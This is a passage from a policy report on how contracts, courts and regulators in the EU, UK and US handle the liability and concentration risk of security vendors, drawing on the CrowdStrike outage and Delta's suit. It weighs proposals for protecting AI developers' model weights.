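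Of Delta's claims, trespass bears most directly on who controls updates. Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers anyway. If Delta wins this claim, vendors may have to treat a customer's update settings as a legal limit on their access. A clearer contract would state whether those settings cover content updates as well as new versions of the agent.

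CrowdStrike and Delta were still in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, according to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026. No court had decided whether Delta could recover more than the cap.

Others have had even less success.

| Claimant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Airline passengers | A federal judge dismissed their suit in June 2025 because a law deregulating airlines overrides such claims. An appeals court agreed in May 2026, and a passenger asked the Supreme Court to hear the case that September |
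| CrowdStrike's shareholders | The same judge dismissed their suit in January 2026, and they did not appeal |

Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* says the passenger ruling effectively protects CrowdStrike from consumers harmed by disruptions at its customers. Curley (2026), in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, reports that a passenger has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case because appeals courts disagree about the airline law. That law wouldn't protect a vendor whose product had disrupted an AI service, but the service's users would still have no contract with the vendor.

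CrowdStrike's filings, including *Commitments and Contingencies*, show about $196 million in outage-related expenses after insurance by the end of April 2026, less than 40% of what Delta alone claims. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says insurance will cover them in full.

Insurance may not cover a customer's losses either. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer is contesting a claim by United Airlines, arguing that third parties have already compensated the airline.

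An AI developer on standard terms would be in a similar position. *The CrowdStrike Outage and the Importance of Requiring Limitation of Liability* quotes a CrowdStrike clause that caps liability at the fees for the product's subscription term. If a developer pays $300,000 a year for three years, the cap is $900,000. If a faulty update then stops 1,000 machines with eight processors each, and each processor costs $2 an hour, the developer loses $16,000 an hour in idle processor time and reaches the cap after about 56 hours. If thieves steal the weights of a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, the cap covers about 1% of that cost. The developer might not recover even these amounts, because the clause also excludes consequential losses.

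Proving gross negligence to break a liability cap can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, if not millions, according to lawyers cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. If Delta had a 5% chance of recovering $500 million instead of $9 million, the attempt would be worth about $25 million on average. For a developer that lost $5 million under a $900,000 cap, an attempt with the same chance would be worth only $205,000. The commentator Kolochenko, quoted by Security Management, expects most plaintiffs in such cases to win only nominally, because most security vendors' contracts cap or exclude these damages.

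### What NIST's profile adds

A customer could ask a vendor to follow a recognised standard instead of negotiating every duty. NIST's Cyber AI Profile is the most relevant one in the United States, but it isn't final. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, accepted comments until 30 January 2026, and planned a fuller public draft before the final version.

The profile adds advice on AI in three areas to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, including their models, data and supply chains. "Defend" covers the opportunities and difficulties of using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers preparing for attackers who use AI. Under "Secure" and "Defend", the owner of a learned detector should protect the detector's model and data and decide which of its actions need human review.

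The underlying framework also recommends that organisations put security requirements into suppliers' contracts, monitor suppliers and plan for the end of the relationship. The framework is voluntary and sets no maximum miss rate. It becomes binding on a vendor mainly when a contract or another rule refers to it. Such a contract should name the version, because the profile is likely to change.

### Rules for banks and their suppliers

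European law deals with dependence on vendors most directly in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since 17 January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial companies fully responsible for meeting their legal duties even when they buy technology from outside vendors.

Article 29 of DORA requires a financial company to assess concentration risk before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function. The company must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier, and whether it already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other critical functions. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers. DORA sets no maximum share for any supplier, so a company that has done this assessment may still buy everything from one supplier.

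Article 28 requires a documented and sufficiently tested exit strategy for these functions, with alternative suppliers and a plan for moving data. Article 30 lists the clauses the contract must contain, including incident assistance, termination rights, access for auditors and supervisors, and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. A bank therefore has a legal reason to insist on several clauses that a small AI developer would struggle to obtain.

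Every financial company also keeps a register of its technology contracts. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use these registers to designate critical suppliers. They consider how far a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much those customers depend on it for critical functions and how hard the supplier would be to replace. They also consider indirect dependence through subcontractors, which a bank could miss if it looked only at its own contracts.

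In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and Equinix. None of the 19 is mainly a security vendor. Each company has a lead authority, which can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a company refuses to cooperate with its inquiries, the lead authority can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. It can't fine a company for rejecting its recommendations, but as a last resort national supervisors can make banks stop using the service.

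The British regime works similarly, but the Treasury designates the suppliers. It can do so only if a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Rules from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority took effect on 1 January 2025. Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves every year and report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers.

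Neither regime covers an AI developer's purchase of a detector to protect its weights. Both may still affect the developer as a supplier, because a bank that uses its model for an important function must obtain audit and exit rights from the developer. The developer could then have to be more open with its customers than its security vendor has to be with it, and should check for this before signing a contract with either.

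### European rules that reach AI developers

Other EU laws apply outside finance.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud, data-centre and managed security services | National laws were due by 17 October 2024, and many countries were late |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of software and connected devices | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
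| AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers of such models, with added security duties for the most capable ones | Duties from 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of AI for listed uses or regulated products | Moved from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to manage risks from their direct suppliers, taking account of each supplier's vulnerabilities and product quality. Covered organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures and can be liable for failures. Training a model doesn't by itself bring a company under NIS2, but renting out computing power or running a data centre for others can.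 Companies that operate security tools for customers are covered directly, unlike those that only sell the software.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to design secure products, repair flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also report an actively exploited flaw within 24 hours of learning of it. The Act lists antivirus software and systems that collect security logs among "important" products, and puts firewalls and intrusion detection systems in a stricter class that needs an outside assessment. These assessments cover the product's own security, not how many attacks it detects.

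The Act also requires makers to turn on automatic security updates by default, where appropriate, but to let users opt out or postpone them. This would help customers that want to test a repair before installing it. Content updates, such as new lists of suspicious patterns, may not count as security updates because they repair nothing in the product. The CrowdStrike outage involved a content update, so customers still need a contractual right to delay such updates.

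Most security detectors fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act treats AI used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but its recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. The delay to the high-risk rules, reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), therefore changes little for buyers of such tools.

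The Act's duties on general-purpose models are more relevant here. Article 55 requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Its security measures include endpoint or intrusion detection tools on all networks and devices, and it gives developers five days to report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights.

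The code could therefore make AI developers more dependent on security vendors, since most will buy these tools. The legal duty still falls on the developer, which can't meet it just by naming a respected supplier. The developer should at least make sure its vendor is required to report a breach quickly enough for the developer to meet its own deadline.

### What reaches security suppliers in the United States

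US rules on AI developers mostly don't regulate their security suppliers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. It doesn't specify which security products they should use or give them rights against vendors.

Of two state measures on audits from 2026, Illinois's SB 315 is aimed at frontier AI developers, while California's AB 1405 is mainly aimed at the auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Such rules could make audits more trustworthy, but neither measure is aimed at the vendors that supply developers' detectors. An auditor who wanted to examine a detector would generally have only the access that the developer's contract provides.

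The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar limit. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and specialist security vendors such as CrowdStrike did not sign it. A developer could ask its external auditor to review its security suppliers, but the vendors would not have to cooperate.

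The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate serious cyber incidents, with members from government and industry. In 2024 the board found that a chain of avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. It had no power to compel evidence and relied on companies to cooperate. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telecommunications companies. The board never investigated the CrowdStrike outage, and the most detailed public account of that failure is still CrowdStrike's own.

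Regulators investigated the outage's effects on travellers through an inquiry into Delta, CrowdStrike's customer. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the government has ended that inquiry. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission have also asked CrowdStrike for information about the outage and about some of the company's revenue.

### Four proposals and their costs

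**Mandatory investigation.** A permanent board with the power to obtain records could investigate failures at security vendors, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Such a board might have determined whether Irregular's incidents had one cause or several. If an investigation took ten people six months and cost $2 million, that would be small compared with losses in the billions. The main difficulty is that companies may write less down if claimants can use the findings against them. US law bars the use of the transport board's accident reports in suits for damages, and a cyber board could follow the same rule. It would also need members who don't work for the vendor or its rivals.

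**Concentration reporting.** AI developers could tell a regulator, in confidence, which company supplies each layer of their security and which cloud hosts it. The regulator could then count how many training clusters run the same security agent, a figure that is now missing. Thousands of companies already supply such information for DORA's registers, though it takes a good deal of paperwork. There are only a few frontier developers, and a list of ten or twenty products from each might be enough. The combined list would be valuable to an attacker, so the regulator should store as little detail as possible.

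**Minimum diversity.** A cap on each vendor's market share is harder to justify for AI developers. Suppose five developers would all choose the same vendor, which has a 1% chance a year of letting an intruder into its customers' systems. A 50% cap would allow only two of them to use it. If two of the others used a vendor with a 2% risk and the fifth used one with a 3% risk, the chance that an intruder reached at least one developer would rise from 1% to 5.9%. The chance that one intrusion reached all five would fall from 1% to almost nothing. A regulator worried about simultaneous outages might accept this trade-off, but one worried about the theft of a single dangerous model should not. The calculation assumes that attackers don't try harder to break into a vendor with more customers.

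Requiring separation of control within each developer would cost less. A rule could bar whoever controls the detector from also controlling the only copy of the logs or the limit on outbound traffic. The developer could still choose the best detector available.

**Vendor liability.** Higher liability would give vendors a stronger reason to test their updates. Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion of losses. If it had to cover all of them, the cost would average $100 million a year, or $4,000 for each of 25,000 customers. Customers might be willing to pay that, but the vendor would need the full $5 billion in the year of the failure, and insurers are wary of losses that hit many customers at once.

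Liability should also depend on the type of failure. A vendor controls how it tests and releases updates, so it can reasonably pay more for failures caused by skipping testing or release steps. It has much less control over whether an intruder invents a new kind of attack that its model misses. If vendors had to pay for every missed attack, they would probably set their detectors to raise far more alerts, and customers would pay for the extra analysts to review them.

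The US government proposed a version of this in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which called for holding software makers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and protecting those that followed good practice. Congress did not enact the proposal. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes it easier for individuals to claim for injury or damaged property. A company can't use it to recover its own business losses, so it would not have helped Delta.

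Opponents of all four proposals argue that compliance favours large vendors. A duty that costs $2 million a year takes 10% of revenue from a vendor with $20 million in annual sales, but 0.05% from one with $4 billion. If small vendors left, customers would have fewer alternatives and the market would become more concentrated. This is a serious objection to outside assessments of every product and to long contracts that only a large legal department can handle.

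This objection is weaker against duties that depend on a vendor's reach. Regulators could investigate only failures that affected many machines or an important AI developer, and require staged rollouts only from vendors with many privileged agents in use. Designating a supplier for oversight can attract customers by looking like official approval, so British rules forbid designated suppliers from presenting it as an endorsement. A small vendor that protects a frontier developer's weights still needs strict supervision, because a thief needs only one copy of them. The developer could pay for that vendor's audit and, if the contract allowed it, share the results with the vendor's other customers.
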